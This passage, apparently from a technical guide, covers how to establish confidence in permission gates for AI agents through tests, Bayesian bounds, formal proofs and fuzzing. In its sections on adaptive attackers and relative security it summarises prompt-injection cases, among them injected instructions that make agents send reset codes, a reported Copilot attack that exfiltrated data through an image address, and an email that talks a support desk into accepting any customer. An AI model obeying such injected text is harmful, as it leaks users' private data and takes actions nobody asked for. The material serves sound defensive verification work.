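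In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a short retrospective on their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) write that fast computers have made very long simulated test runs feasible. With so many tests, confidence depends less on statistics than on whether the test software and the oracle are trustworthy. They also write that how much reliability anyone can claim depends on the system and the evidence available about it, and they reject the common reading that the 1993 paper set a fixed limit of about one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses.

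### Combining passes with earlier evidence

Before testing starts, the firm's engineers may have reviewed the gate's code, proved some of its properties, or used an earlier version for years. Bayesian methods combine this evidence with the test results. The assessor first spreads probability over the possible failure rates, which gives a prior distribution, and then revises it after the tests.

A strong prior can make up for a shortage of tests, but the conclusion then depends mostly on the prior. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of an assessor who wants to conclude that software has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, but can test it for only 1,000 hours. The assessor has to more or less believe that conclusion before testing starts.

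Evidence rarely justifies a complete prior. An assessor might defend being 90 per cent sure that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, but have no grounds for saying how the probability is spread within that range. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only the beliefs the assessor can defend. It uses the prior that gives the least favourable answer among all those consistent with these beliefs.

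Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, discuss a case simple enough to work through. Let $\theta$ be the assessor's probability, before testing, that the gate has no faults at all. If it does have faults, the assessor makes no assumption about its failure rate $x$. After $k$ passes and no failures, the probability that the gate handles the next $m$ calls correctly is at least

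$$\min_{0 < x \le 1} \frac{\theta + (1-\theta)(1-x)^{k+m}}{\theta + (1-\theta)(1-x)^{k}}$$

A high failure rate would probably have shown up in the tests, and a very low one would probably do no harm in the next $m$ calls, so the worst case is a failure rate between the two. With $\theta = 0.9$ and $m = k$, the minimum probability of no failures in the next $m$ calls is about 97.4 per cent, whereas an assessor who started with no particular belief would give an even chance. With ten times as many future calls as tests, the minimum is about 92.7 per cent. With no tests, it would be 90 per cent.

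One failure in the tests reduces the guaranteed probability to zero, because it proves that the gate has a fault, and the assessor's only reason to think the failure rate was low was that the gate might have none. To get a useful answer after a failure, the assessor needs evidence that the gate would be reliable even with some faults.

This caution can require many more tests. Salako and Muhammad considered three claims about future operation, each of which needs 4,602 failure-free tests under a uniform prior, which treats all failure rates as equally likely. When they kept only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of failure rate, and assumed the worst within each range, the number of tests required rose to between about 39,000 and 52,000, depending on the claim and the ranges. The method prevents an assessor from adding unsupported detail to a prior, but somebody still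 has to justify the 90 per cent. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that such starting beliefs strongly influence the result for extremely reliable software.

### Where the assumptions fail for a gate

The bound of $3/p$ assumes that the test calls are drawn independently from the same distribution as the calls in use, that the software does not change, and that the oracle is correct. Each of these assumptions can fail for a gate.

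Tests are most obviously not independent when a tester repeats the same call. For a fixed rule, 3,000 repetitions in the same state amount to one test. Repetition can be useful with a model judge, whose answers may vary, but it gives information only about that one call. Small variations on a call add little more. If a tester generates 2,995 calls from 50 templates, and the gate treats all calls from one template alike, the calls amount to only 50 tests. Passing them rules out failure rates above about 5.8 per cent, whereas passing 2,995 independent tests would rule out rates above about 0.1 per cent.

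Salako and Zhao studied assessors who suspect that test results are related. In the extreme case, where one pass guarantees that all later tests pass, software with a failure rate just above one in 10,000 has a 99.99 per cent chance of passing the whole suite, however long it is. They then modelled an assessor who sees a 5 per cent chance that passes and failures come in clusters. As the clean run grew longer, the assessor's worst-case confidence rose to a peak and eventually fell towards zero.

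This makes sense because a very long clean run is also what a tester would see if all the tests were easy or the oracle could not detect failures. An assessor who can't rule out those explanations has no reason to be reassured by more passes. Preliminary results suggested that the effect is much weaker if the assessor has some prior confidence that the software has no faults.

Even if the test calls are independent, their distribution matters. Suppose 1 per cent of the forbidden deletions in use involve file names with accented letters, the gate wrongly allows all of them, and the test generator uses only plain letters. The gate can pass any number of tests and still fail on 1 per cent of forbidden deletions. The firm could draw its tests from a record of calls the agent has proposed, but few of those will be forbidden, and a new model may propose different ones. Littlewood and Strigini note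 that an operating system's reliability differs greatly from one site to another, and that testers had no method for converting results from one environment to another.

Developers often break the formula's assumption that the software does not change. They run the suite, repair whatever fails, and run it again until everything passes. This process is bound to end in a clean run however the gate handles other calls, so the formula does not apply to that run. A proper estimate needs new calls that were not used in making the repairs.

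If one of the new calls fails, the developers can't just repair the fault and restart the count from zero. Salako and Muhammad cite work by Littlewood and Wright showing that it is more cautious to keep the failure in the count and assume the repair made no difference. In one example with a uniform prior, a single failure raises the number of tests needed from 4,602 to 9,229. The repair may also have introduced a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse it could make the software.

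An oracle that misses failures makes the bound too low. If it detects only half of all wrong deletions, 2,995 passes rule out failure rates above 0.2 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent. If it never detects that the agent has emptied a file instead of deleting it, no number of passes provides evidence of how often that failure occurs.

### Attackers who adapt

Attackers choose their inputs, so neither a failure rate for randomly drawn calls nor an occurrence score describes the risk they pose well. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), defences that stopped most of a fixed set of attacks failed up to half the time against attackers who could adapt to them.

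*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) tested a system with a formally proved limit on what can authorise an action, and a separate defence against planted instructions, whose strength the researchers could measure but not prove. The measured defence stopped 94 per cent of a fixed set of attacks and did only modestly worse against an adaptive attacker. The proved limit held in all 12 attempts to get past it. Even if those attempts had been independent draws, 12 passes would rule out only attack success rates above about 22 per cent, so most of the confidence in that limit has to come from the proof.

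For a row about an attack, the evidence should therefore include who attacked the gate, how much they knew about it, how long they had and whether they could see the results of earlier attempts. "Two testers with the source code found no way through in three weeks" is more useful than a failure rate. It still covers only those testers and that effort, and a better-equipped attacker might succeed.

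### Why most blocked actions may be legitimate

Testers can also apply the bound to false blocks, using legitimate calls as the tests. Even a low rate of false blocks matters, because most blocks will be false if harmful actions are rare enough, as the example based on the figures from Tripathi and colleagues showed. Axelsson (1999) made this argument about software that looks for break-ins to computer systems, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, and concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor in its performance under reasonable assumptions.

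Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, and the gate blocks every harmful action and 5 per cent of legitimate ones. Out of 100,000 actions, 100 are harmful and 99,900 are legitimate. The gate blocks all 100 harmful actions and 4,995 legitimate ones, so the share of blocked actions that are harmful is

$$\frac{100}{100 + 4{,}995} \approx 0.02$$

The gate blocks every harmful action, but about 98 per cent of its blocks are false, so a manager who reviews them will find only about one harmful action in every 51 blocks.

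A test suite usually contains a much larger share of harmful calls than real work does, so testers should measure the false-block rate separately and combine it with an estimate of how common harmful actions are in use. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, the office gate's false-block rate would have to be about 0.1 per cent for half of its blocks to be correct. To rule out a higher rate with 95 per cent confidence, testers would need to run 2,995 legitimate calls without a false block.

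## What a formal proof of a gate's property establishes

A formal proof can cover every sequence of calls, however long, but it applies to a description of the gate that someone has to write.

### The four parts of a machine-checked proof

A machine-checked proof consists of a model, a specification, a theorem and a checker. For the office agent's second rule, at most one mail per task, the model is a mathematical description of the gate and whatever it interacts with. It lists what the gate stores, here a count of mails, and what can happen, such as a mail call arriving or the mail tool reporting an error. The specification is the required property, that no more than one mail leaves within a task. The theorem states that every run of the model meets the specification, assuming that calls arrive one at a time and no other tool can send mail. The checker is a program, such as Lean or Isabelle,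 that verifies each step of the derivation.

Proof checkers are very good at catching mistakes in reasoning, though they can contain errors themselves, as compilers can. They cannot show whether the theorem was the one needed. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) distinguishes between proving a theorem and applying it to a running system. Lean confirms that the theorem follows from the encoded definitions and assumptions, but applying it requires further assumptions, which someone has to state.

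AI agents now write many proofs, and *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) points out that a successful check does not establish that the agent proved the intended statement. An agent that failed to prove "at most one mail per task" might prove "at most one mail per call" instead, and Lean would accept the proof.

A proof can also be incomplete, because Lean accepts a placeholder for a missing step with only a warning. *PerMIT* (2026), which proves properties of a memory system for agents, therefore includes Lean's report of the axioms behind its main theorems, where any placeholder would appear. A row that cites a proof should include the full theorem and this report.

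### Two gates for one rule

Suppose two programmers each write a gate for the one-mail rule. Both gates keep a count that starts at zero, allow a mail only while the count is zero, and handle calls one at a time. Gate A raises the count before it lets the mail tool run. Gate B raises it only after the tool reports success.

Let $c$ be the count and $s$ the number of mails that have actually left. The rule requires $s \le 1$. For gate A, it is possible to prove something stronger, that after every step

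$$s \le c \le 1$$

The proof is by induction, which means showing that the statement holds at the start and that no step can break it:

1. At the start, $c$ and $s$ are both 0, so the statement holds.
2. If a call is not a mail, neither number changes.
3. If a mail call arrives when $c = 1$, the gate blocks it and neither number changes.
4. If a mail call arrives when $c = 0$, then $s = 0$ as well, because $s \le c$. The gate sets $c$ to 1 and runs the tool, which sends one mail or none. Now $s$ is 0 or 1 and $c$ is 1, so the statement still holds.

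The model has no other steps, so at most one mail leaves, however many calls the agent makes. The argument does not depend on the tool's report, so it holds even if the report is inaccurate.

Using $s \le 1$ alone, the induction would get stuck. The state $c = 0$, $s = 1$ obeys the rule, but the next mail call breaks it. Gate A can never reach that state, and the stronger statement is what rules it out. Gate B reaches it as soon as a mail goes out and the tool reports a timeout:

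| Event | Gate A | Gate B |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $c=0$, $s=0$ | $c=0$, $s=0$ |
| The first mail leaves, but the tool reports a timeout | $c=1$, $s=1$ | $c=0$, $s=1$ |
| The agent tries again | Block; $c=1$, $s=1$ | Allow; the tool reports success; $c=1$, $s=2$ |

Suppose the testers use a mail tool that never fails. Every mail leaves and the tool reports success, so both gates count the first mail and refuse the second. Gate B would pass three million such tests. A proof can miss gate B's fault in the same way. If the model has no tool errors, gate B's mail step raises $c$ and $s$ together, so $s = c$ always holds and the checker accepts a proof that at most one mail leaves. That proof is correct for the model. If the model includes a mail that leaves despite an error report, no such proof exists. A test tool that behaves this way makes gate B fail on the second call.

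Gate A's proof also has an omission, because its model contains no restart. If the gate loses its count when the machine reboots, it can let a second mail through. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) similarly uses induction to prove that an agent can use each approval only once. The proof relies on a record of used approvals that only grows, and the paper lists crash recovery among the things its Lean model does not prove.

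Agents can send a message twice after a misleading error. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) gave agents tools with deliberate faults. In one run, GPT-5.4 mini sent a duplicate mail because the tool had returned a server error, even though the first mail had gone out. In another, Claude Opus 5.5 checked an account's recent posts after a timeout and then published again, but the first post went through late and both appeared. Checking is still worthwhile, since *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) found that checking before a retry significantly reduced duplicates in every setting it tested. But if a gate lowers its count when a mail is proven to have failed, it should not accept a quick look at the sent folder as proof.

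Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, scored agents' decisions after a timeout by replaying each decision under every hidden outcome consistent with what the agent had seen. The model in a proof must cover the same range of outcomes. Their results also suggest keeping the count in the gate instead of relying on the agent. GPT-5.6 Luna could retry safely by reusing a key that lets the tool recognise a repeated request. It did so in 39 of 40 decisions with one description of a spare key in the prompt, and in 10 of 40 with another.

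### Bounded searches and automatic solvers

Induction usually takes human effort or a capable AI to find the right statement. A bounded search needs less thought, because a computer tries every sequence of steps in the model up to a chosen length. If the model includes tool errors, a search of runs with one mail call finds nothing wrong with gate B, but a search of runs with two mail calls finds the double mail.

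A bounded search can sometimes establish a property for runs longer than its bound. In gate A's model, $(c, s)$ can only be $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ or $(1,1)$, and every step from one of these states leads to one of them. A search that keeps track of the states it has visited can stop once it has checked every step from these three, and its result holds for runs of any length. *FCP* (2026) describes another such case. If a rule's verdict on a call depends only on that call and the $d$ calls before it, then under the paper's assumptions any violation also shows up in a run of at most $d+1$ calls from a fresh start. This applies to a rule against two mails within five calls, but not to the one-mail rule, because the earlier mail can lie any number of calls back.

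Otherwise the number of runs grows quickly. *Agenra* includes a search of a task with six tools, which visited 66,575 points in under a second for runs of up to six events, and 12.3 million in about two and a half minutes for runs of up to eight. Runs of four or five events contained no violation, but none of them completed the task. *Agenra* labels such a result vacuous rather than safe, for the same reason that testers pair an attack with a legitimate action.

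An automatic solver such as Z3 takes the model's steps as equations with unknowns and searches for values that satisfy them and also break the rule, rather than going through the runs one at a time. If it were used to check whether gate B can send two mails in two calls, it would return a solution in which the first call reports an error. If it finds that no solution exists, no run of that length breaks the rule. It may also stop without an answer.

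A solver can help with induction too. If the engineer asked it for a state with $s \le 1$ from which gate A's next step breaks the rule, it would return $c = 0$, $s = 1$, which the stronger statement has to exclude. Anyone who relies on a solver's answer that no such state exists usually also relies on the solver, which is a much larger program than the core of Lean that checks proofs.

### Agenra's verified core

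*Agenra* applies all these methods to a working gate. In its main example, an agent has to send Alice the public fields of a private report once. The text must come from a tool that removes the private fields, and the address from a designated directory lookup. The user's permissions and a separate limit set by the application each allow one send. Compiled Lean code checks each call and counts the send against both limits before Python code runs the tool. A failed send still counts, as in gate A.

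The main safety theorems are these:

- Every allowed action stays within both sets of limits, and an address that the policy leaves to be looked up can come only from the designated lookup.
- If a rule says which tool must produce an argument, the argument came from that tool or from a copying step that the rule permits.
- An approval for one exact call works at most once, even if the tool then fails.
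- No outgoing mail contains material derived from a confidential source, unless the material went through a release step that the application trusts.

The Lean proofs connect only a restricted form of the confidentiality theorem to the deployed code. The theorems assume that calls come one at a time, that every relevant action passes through the gate, and that tools do only what their declarations state. The theorems also depend on correct labels, an accurate directory and sound judgement from the people who approve calls.

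The original policy did not specify which tool must produce the text, so it allowed unrelated public text to go to Alice. When the researchers replayed calls from their trials with AI agents, the policy allowed five that it should have rejected, while a handwritten guard used for comparison rejected all five. The new rule also rejects them and still allows all six legitimate orders of work. However, it does not restrict what goes into the tool that removes private fields, so an attacker's text can pass through that tool and reach Alice. These findings are consistent with the theorems, which concern whatever policy the application installs.

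In those trials, fixed attacks made an unguarded Qwen model send the raw report in 15 of 20 episodes. No attack succeeded when either *Agenra* or the hand-written guard was in place. The trials therefore support using a gate, but they provide no evidence that the proofs made this one safer than careful ordinary code.

### How a wider permission can break a workflow

Much of *Agenra* concerns what happens when somebody changes a policy. Suppose a task has to delete file A and file B once each. The policy first lists a permission for one deletion of B, then a permission for one deletion of A. The gate counts each call against the first permission that matches it and has uses left. The agent deletes A and then B, and both deletions succeed.

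Now an administrator widens the first permission to cover either file. Deleting A uses up that permission, and the agent then can't delete B because the only permission left is for A. The broader policy has broken a legitimate workflow, and it also allows two deletions of A, which the old policy did not.

A better rule for choosing permissions would not always help. Suppose one permission allows a single deletion of either A or B, and another allows a single deletion of either A or C. After deleting A, the agent may need to delete B or C. Whichever permission the gate uses for A, it will have to block one of those second deletions, unless it can delay choosing a permission or change its choice later.

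*Agenra* therefore treats safety and workflow preservation as separate properties. Raising the report task's send limit from one to two preserves every workflow but permits a second email, which the task forbids. In a test of the deletion policy, removing the permission for A allowed nothing forbidden but left only one of six required workflows intact.

Lean certifies that a revision preserves workflows by checking that every charge that succeeds under the old policy has a matching charge that succeeds under the new one, and that the counters remain suitably related afterwards. Induction extends this to workflows of any length. The proof assumes that tools return the same results under both policies.

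The researchers tested the method on 51 revisions they wrote, including all 24 orderings of a four-permission policy. A separately written program found that 21 of the revisions preserved every workflow, and the checks certified those 21 and no others. Sixteen could be certified from the form of the change alone, such as a higher quota or a swap of permissions that never apply to the same call. The other five needed a custom relation between the old and new counters, and two of those five still broke the separate safety specification.

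A perfect score on revisions the researchers wrote themselves doesn't show how well the method would work on changes administrators actually make. A revision that the checks don't certify may still preserve every workflow.

### Why secrecy needs two runs

A single run can show that a gate breaks the one-mail rule, as gate B's double mail does, but showing that a gate breaks secrecy requires comparing two runs. Suppose a gate let the office agent mail the accountant after reading the salary list, and the agent proposed a meeting on Tuesday if the director earned more than a certain amount and on Wednesday otherwise. A mail proposing Tuesday would not expose the leak, because an agent that always proposed Tuesday would send the same mail. A second run with the same requests and a different salary list would expose it, if the mail then proposed Wednesday.

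The classical definition of secrecy, noninterference, therefore covers every pair of runs $r_1$ and $r_2$:

$$\text{In}(r_1) = \text{In}(r_2) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{Out}(r_1) = \text{Out}(r_2)$$

Here $\text{In}$ is everything that goes into a run except the secrets, and $\text{Out}$ is what outsiders observe. To test secrecy, a tester runs the task twice with different salary lists and keeps everything else the same, including the AI model's random choices. Any difference in what outsiders observe refutes secrecy. If there is no difference, the mail might still depend on another person's salary. A proof can cover every such pair of runs by showing that if two runs look the same to an outsider at the start, they still look the same after every step.

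*Agenra* tracks where a mail's contents came from instead of comparing pairs of runs, and states that its confidentiality theorem is not a noninterference theorem.

### Defining security against injected instructions

Noninterference is too strict for many useful agents. An assistant that answers meeting requests with the user's calendar reveals private information on purpose. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, instead compares the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and the same monitor, but whose AI model never obeys instructions in untrusted text. A leak is a pair of runs with the same attacker's text and different secrets, in which the attacker observes something different. The agent is relatively secure if, for all secrets $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$,

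$$\text{the agent leaks } (\sigma_1, \sigma_2) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the reference leaks } (\sigma_1, \sigma_2)$$

The attacker may need to send the reference a different text to get the same result. For example, the assistant still passes if an injected instruction makes it send its calendar, because a genuine meeting request would make the reference send the calendar too. It fails if the instruction makes it send a password reset code, because no email would make the reference do that.

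Dongol wrote the definitions in Isabelle and proved or refuted relative security for 25 small example agents. In the most general result, a monitor permanently withdraws every tool an injected instruction could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text. With such a monitor, every plan is relatively secure against an attacker who observes the contents and order of messages. The proof assumes that each injected instruction is a single call and that the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance. Withdrawing the tools any later than the first untrusted read is too late, because an injected call can go out before then.

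In one example, a monitor allows the agent to send only one message. The agent plans to answer a meeting request by sending the calendar, but an injected instruction makes it send the reset code first, which uses up the allowance. Gate A's theorem still holds because at most one message is sent, even though it is the wrong message. If the agent sends its planned message before it reads untrusted text, no injected send can get through.

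Several verdicts depend on what the attacker can observe. In another example, the user approves the exact text of a reply, and an injected instruction tries to send private data instead. The monitor blocks that call unless the private data match the approved reply, so an attacker who observes only contents and order learns nothing. When they match, the reply goes out one step early, so an attacker who observes timing learns that they match.

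The definition based on message contents and order also misses some leaks, because it covers only pairs of runs in which the same number of messages reach the attacker between reads. If a secret determines whether an extra message is sent, the two runs fall outside the comparison, and the leak does not violate the definition.

Relative security can also accept too much. Suppose the reference reveals to an outsider only whether a guess at a secret is right, while an injected instruction makes the agent reveal the whole secret. The agent still satisfies relative security, because for any two secrets, some guess submitted to the reference would also distinguish them. A stricter version, which fixes the reference's input without regard to the secrets, rejects this agent. Both versions accept a monitor that refuses every call.

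Relative security covers only leaks. Dongol (2026), in *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, adds relative integrity, which asks whether the reference could have taken the same actions given the same trusted inputs. Relative robustness also requires the same reference runs to reproduce both the leak and the actions. The definitions disagree about several agents:

| Agent | Relative security | Relative integrity | Relative robustness |
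|---|---|---|---|
| An assistant that an injected instruction causes to send its usual reply twice | holds | fails | fails |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot in a reported attack that hid user data in an image address | fails | holds | fails |
| A support desk whose AI model an email persuades to accept any customer | holds | holds | fails |
| An email summariser that loses its web tool on reading untrusted text | holds | holds | holds |

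The duplicate reply reveals nothing new, but nobody asked for it. Copilot already included images in its answers, so requesting one was not a new kind of action, but the request carried private data. The support desk meets the security and integrity definitions because an honest customer with the right credentials would learn the same details and receive the same reply. It fails the robustness definition because a single email works for every customer, which is impossible with the reference. Dongol fixes this by comparing the credentials in ordinary code. If the only claim in a safety case is that a gate is "proved secure against prompt injection", it could mean any of these definitions.

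None of these results applies directly to the office agent, because they require a plan fixed before the agent reads untrusted text, and the office agent's model chooses each call as it goes. For the work on relative security, Claude Code helped generate the theorems and proofs, and Isabelle checked every proof. Dongol compared the paper's definitions and theorems with their Isabelle versions, a comparison Isabelle cannot make.

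### Tests, bounded checks and proofs compared

| Evidence | What it covers | What it assumes | What it leaves open | Result for gate B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test pass | The real software on the calls that somebody ran | The oracle is right, and the test tools behave like the real ones | All other calls, and tool behaviour that never occurred in the tests | Passes if the test mail tool never fails |
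| Bounded check | Every run of the model up to a chosen length | The model includes every outcome that matters, and the search program or solver is correct | Longer runs, unless a separate argument covers them, and differences between model and software | Finds the double mail in two calls if the model includes misleading tool errors |
| Proof by induction | Every run of the model, of any length | The theorem's assumptions hold in use, and the checker is correct | Whether the specification is the right one, and differences between model and software | Impossible if the model includes misleading tool errors, and possible if it has no tool errors |

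## What a proof leaves out, and how testing covers part of it

Even with a proof that gate A sends at most one mail per task, the office agent could still send two. The failure might be in a part of the software that no theorem covers, or the installed gate might differ from the model used in the proof. The operating system under the gate might have a fault, or the proof software might have accepted a false statement. Testers who know what a proof leaves out can focus their tests there.

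### Fuzzing a verified program

The software library zlib compresses and decompresses data. Ten AI agents built a version of it in Lean, called lean-zip, and proved it correct. One of the main theorems is that for any data $x$ smaller than one gigabyte,

$$\text{decompress}(\text{compress}(x)) = x$$

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* is a blogger's account of trying to break it. The blogger first deleted the theorems and the documentation, because an AI agent that knew the code was verified might give up early. Claude then fuzzed what remained. In about 19 hours, 16 fuzzers ran the program 105,823,818 times, alongside tools that detect memory errors, such as writing beyond the end of a buffer.

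Claude found no memory errors in the proved code, but it found two bugs outside it. One was in lean-zip's archive-opening code, which no theorem covered. An archive's header gives the size of the archive's contents, and the program reserved that much memory without checking it against the actual file size, so a false header could crash the program.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that compiled Lean programs rely on for tasks such as reserving memory. When a program requested an extremely large buffer, the size calculation wrapped round to a small number, so the runtime reserved a tiny buffer and the program read far more data into it than it could hold. When the blogger wrote, the bug affected every version of Lean and a fix was pending. The runtime is part of the trusted base, since every proof about a running Lean program depends on the runtime being correct.

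The fuzzers had a good way to detect memory errors but no comparable way to detect wrong results, so the clean record is mainly evidence of memory safety. It also doesn't give a failure rate, because fuzzers don't draw their inputs at random from real use. The theorem would be satisfied even by two functions that return their input unchanged and compress nothing. It also covers only data that lean-zip itself has compressed, and an attacker would send something else. lean-zip also has proofs about the compression format, which rule out some of these possibilities.

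kirancodes.me compares the result with a 2011 study of compilers, in which random testing found no bugs in the verified optimisation stages of a compiler called CompCert but did find some in its unverified front end. The office gate could have a similar weak spot. The proof about its mail count begins with a call that other code has already classified as mail or not mail, so that other code needs tests.

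### Theorems that hold for empty reasons

A theorem can also cover the right part of the program and still establish nothing useful. Most theorems about software have the form "for every run $r$, if the assumptions $A$ hold, then the specification $S$ holds":

$$\forall r:\; A(r) \Rightarrow S(r)$$

If no run satisfies the assumptions, the theorem is true whatever the specification is. Hardware verification engineers call such a result vacuous. Two contradictory assumptions are enough to cause it, and the contradiction can be hard to spot if different people wrote the assumptions.

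A missing step in the model has a similar effect. Suppose the firm decides that every mail needs an approval, and an engineer adds this condition to the model of gate B but forgets the step where a manager records the approval. No mail can then leave in the model, so the checker accepts a proof that at most one mail leaves per task, even though the real gate B sends two whenever the mail tool gives a misleading error report.

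The engineer can check the proof in much the same way as a passed test. The engineer can prove that the model has at least one run in which a mail leaves, and can remove the mechanism from the model to confirm that the proof then fails. The engineer can also check that the model can reproduce a log from the working gate. Here the model would fail at the first approved mail, which would expose the step missing from the model.

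*Beyond Natural Language* (2026) uses something like the removal check. The paper describes a language in which AI agents record scientific claims and the support for them. The researchers ran the language's checker on 655 programs, switching off one check at a time. Without the check for complete support, the checker accepted 18 defective programs that it normally rejects. Without a check on how conflicts are covered, it accepted five. All other outcomes stayed the same. If switching off a check had changed nothing, that check might have been redundant, or the 655 programs might never have tested it.

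### When the model differs from the code

Even a substantial theorem about a good model applies to the installed gate only if the gate behaves like the model. *PerMIT*, which deals with an agent's long-term memory, is unusually explicit about this. Its main theorem on actions is that every argument reaching a sensitive tool is either something the user typed or a value the user confirmed in that exact form for that exact tool. Lean has checked the theorem for an interpreter written in Lean, a small program that models the memory system. It has not checked that the interpreter matches the software real agents would use or the fuller rules in the paper's text.

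The paper lists ten differences between the Lean model and those rules. One arises when a call has two values to confirm and the user accepts the first but refuses the second, so the call doesn't run. Under the paper's rules, the first confirmation stays on record for later calls. The Lean model records confirmations only when the call runs, and a proof on paper covers the case where it doesn't. The part of the system in which many users pool their confirmations also has only paper proofs, as do its probability bounds.

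Testers can start from a list like this. For the call with two values, a tester could accept one, refuse the other, and then check which later calls the real system lets through without asking again. *PerMIT* also has eight scenarios, including a blocked injection and the reuse of a confirmed value, that Lean runs and checks whenever somebody builds the project.

Writing the model also uncovered mistakes in the rules, and the researchers corrected the specification in three places. One correction was that the system must not notify the agent whenever pasted text arrives. The agent could react to the notice alone, so an attacker could influence it without the user being shown anything. The theorem on the agent's reasoning rules out such influence.

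Developers can narrow the gap by running the proved code itself, as *Agenra* does for its checking core, or by translating the production code into the proof language. A presentation by the developers of Lean describes Aeneas, a tool that translates Rust programs into Lean. Microsoft uses it to verify the code its engineers wrote for its main cryptographic library. This avoids writing a separate model by hand, but the translator becomes part of the trusted base.

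### Comparing production code with a proved model

A third approach uses two versions of the gate. Engineers write a simple version in a proof language and prove its properties, then write a fast version for everyday use. In a process called differential testing, a test program generates random situations, gives each one to both versions and compares their verdicts. Cedar, Amazon's language for authorization rules, is a well-known example of this approach. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a monitor for AI agents, suggests following Cedar when a monitor has to handle many actions quickly, with the specification in Lean and the running version in a language such as Rust.

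Suppose the office agent has one tool for new emails and another for replies. Gate A's proved model keeps a single count for both, but the programmer gave the fast version a separate count for each. In a random sequence where a reply follows a new email, the model, which serves as the oracle, blocks the reply, and the fast version allows it.

The proof and the comparison support each other in a way that a simple inequality makes precise. For a randomly chosen call,

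$$\Pr(\text{code wrongly allows}) \le \Pr(\text{code and model disagree}) + \Pr(\text{model wrongly allows})$$

The proof shows that the last term is zero, so only the disagreement term needs testing. By the usual calculation, three million comparisons without a disagreement rule out a disagreement rate above about one in a million.

That figure is an average over all calls. If only one call in 1,000 is forbidden, a disagreement rate of one in a million could still mean that the fast version allows one forbidden call in 1,000. The test program should therefore generate far more forbidden calls than ordinary work produces. It also has to start from realistic histories, because a disagreement over counts shows up only when the history already includes a mail.

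Both versions might still share a mistake, such as ignoring the reply tool because it isn't in the specification. *Beyond Natural Language* also uses Lean as the standard for checking a separate program written in Haskell.

### The trusted base

A proof about code relies on a trusted base, which is everything the proof assumes to be correct. The clearest account of a trusted base is the one for seL4, a microkernel, which is the small central part of an operating system that controls what other programs may do. The original report, *seL4*, proves that the kernel's C code meets an abstract specification, assuming that the compiler, assembly code, hardware and boot code are correct.

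Later work shortened this list. According to seL4's website, an automatic tool verifies the output of the compiler and linker if engineers compile the kernel with moderate optimisation, so nobody has to trust either program. Faults could remain in the handwritten assembly, the boot code, and the code that manages the processor's caches and its store of recent address translations. People review these parts by hand.

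seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* explains that the proofs hold only if nobody has tampered with the hardware, it runs within its operating conditions, and it behaves as the formal model predicts. The proofs also make assumptions about direct memory access, which lets a device write to memory without going through the processor.

According to *Which code is verified?*, an answer on the project's forum, every C function in the verified file either has a proof, has an explicit assumption attached, or is never called by the kernel. If anything is missing, the proof fails. A reader can therefore find out exactly which functions rely on assumptions instead of proofs. seL4's site warns that the proved properties depend on the processor and configuration, so a firm that installed its gate on seL4 would have to check that the proofs cover its setup.

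*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) shows that these assumptions can matter in practice. The researchers examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems with machine-checked proofs that run on several computers exchanging messages. Through code review and testing, they found 16 bugs, many of them serious. Some crashed servers, and others made the system return wrong results.

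The post *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Faria, 2017), sent to a mailing list on system safety, quotes the paper's finding that those bugs were in the specifications, the tools around the proofs, and the shim layer, which is the unproved code that connects a proved program to the network and the disk. The researchers spent more than eight months on the work and found no bugs in the proved protocols, though they searched specifically for them.

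The study is encouraging about the proofs themselves, but someone building a gate should worry about the parts around them. The office gate also has a shim layer, which reads tool calls, stores the mail count and passes allowed mails to the mail tool. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes on the study, gives an example of a specification whose guarantee that something happens at most once may be too weak or too strong. The office agent's mail rule is meant to provide the same kind of guarantee. The notes suggest looking for such bugs by testing the specification and fuzzing the interfaces.

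Many assumptions can be tested directly. The theorem about gate A assumes that calls arrive one at a time, so a tester can send two at once. It also assumes that no other tool can send mail, so the tester can try to send mail through each of the others. If a later version of the proof assumes that the mail count survives a restart, the tester can cut the power just after the gate reports that it has saved the count. Each of these tests could show that the theorem doesn't apply to the machine on the firm's premises, though none would reveal much about the proved code.

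### When the proof system accepts a false statement

Finally, the proof software itself could be wrong. Lean has a small kernel that checks proofs, but its `native_decide` shortcut also lets an author settle a question by compiling and running a program. Lean then treats the program's answer as an axiom, a statement it accepts without proof.

*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a fault that the security firm Trail of Bits found in a Lean function that extracts part of a text. When asked for one byte at an absurdly distant position, the function's logical definition gives an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole original. Lean's ordinary evaluation could therefore prove that the result was empty, while `native_decide`, which relies on the compiled version, could prove that it was not. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so Trail of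 Bits used this one to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem, whose real proof is extremely long.

The fault affects all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1. About 90 minutes after the report, a developer proposed a fix for a memory-safety problem in the same function, and the Lean team had merged it within roughly three hours. Another developer removed the remaining mismatch five days after the report. Release candidate 4.34.0-rc1 contains the patch.

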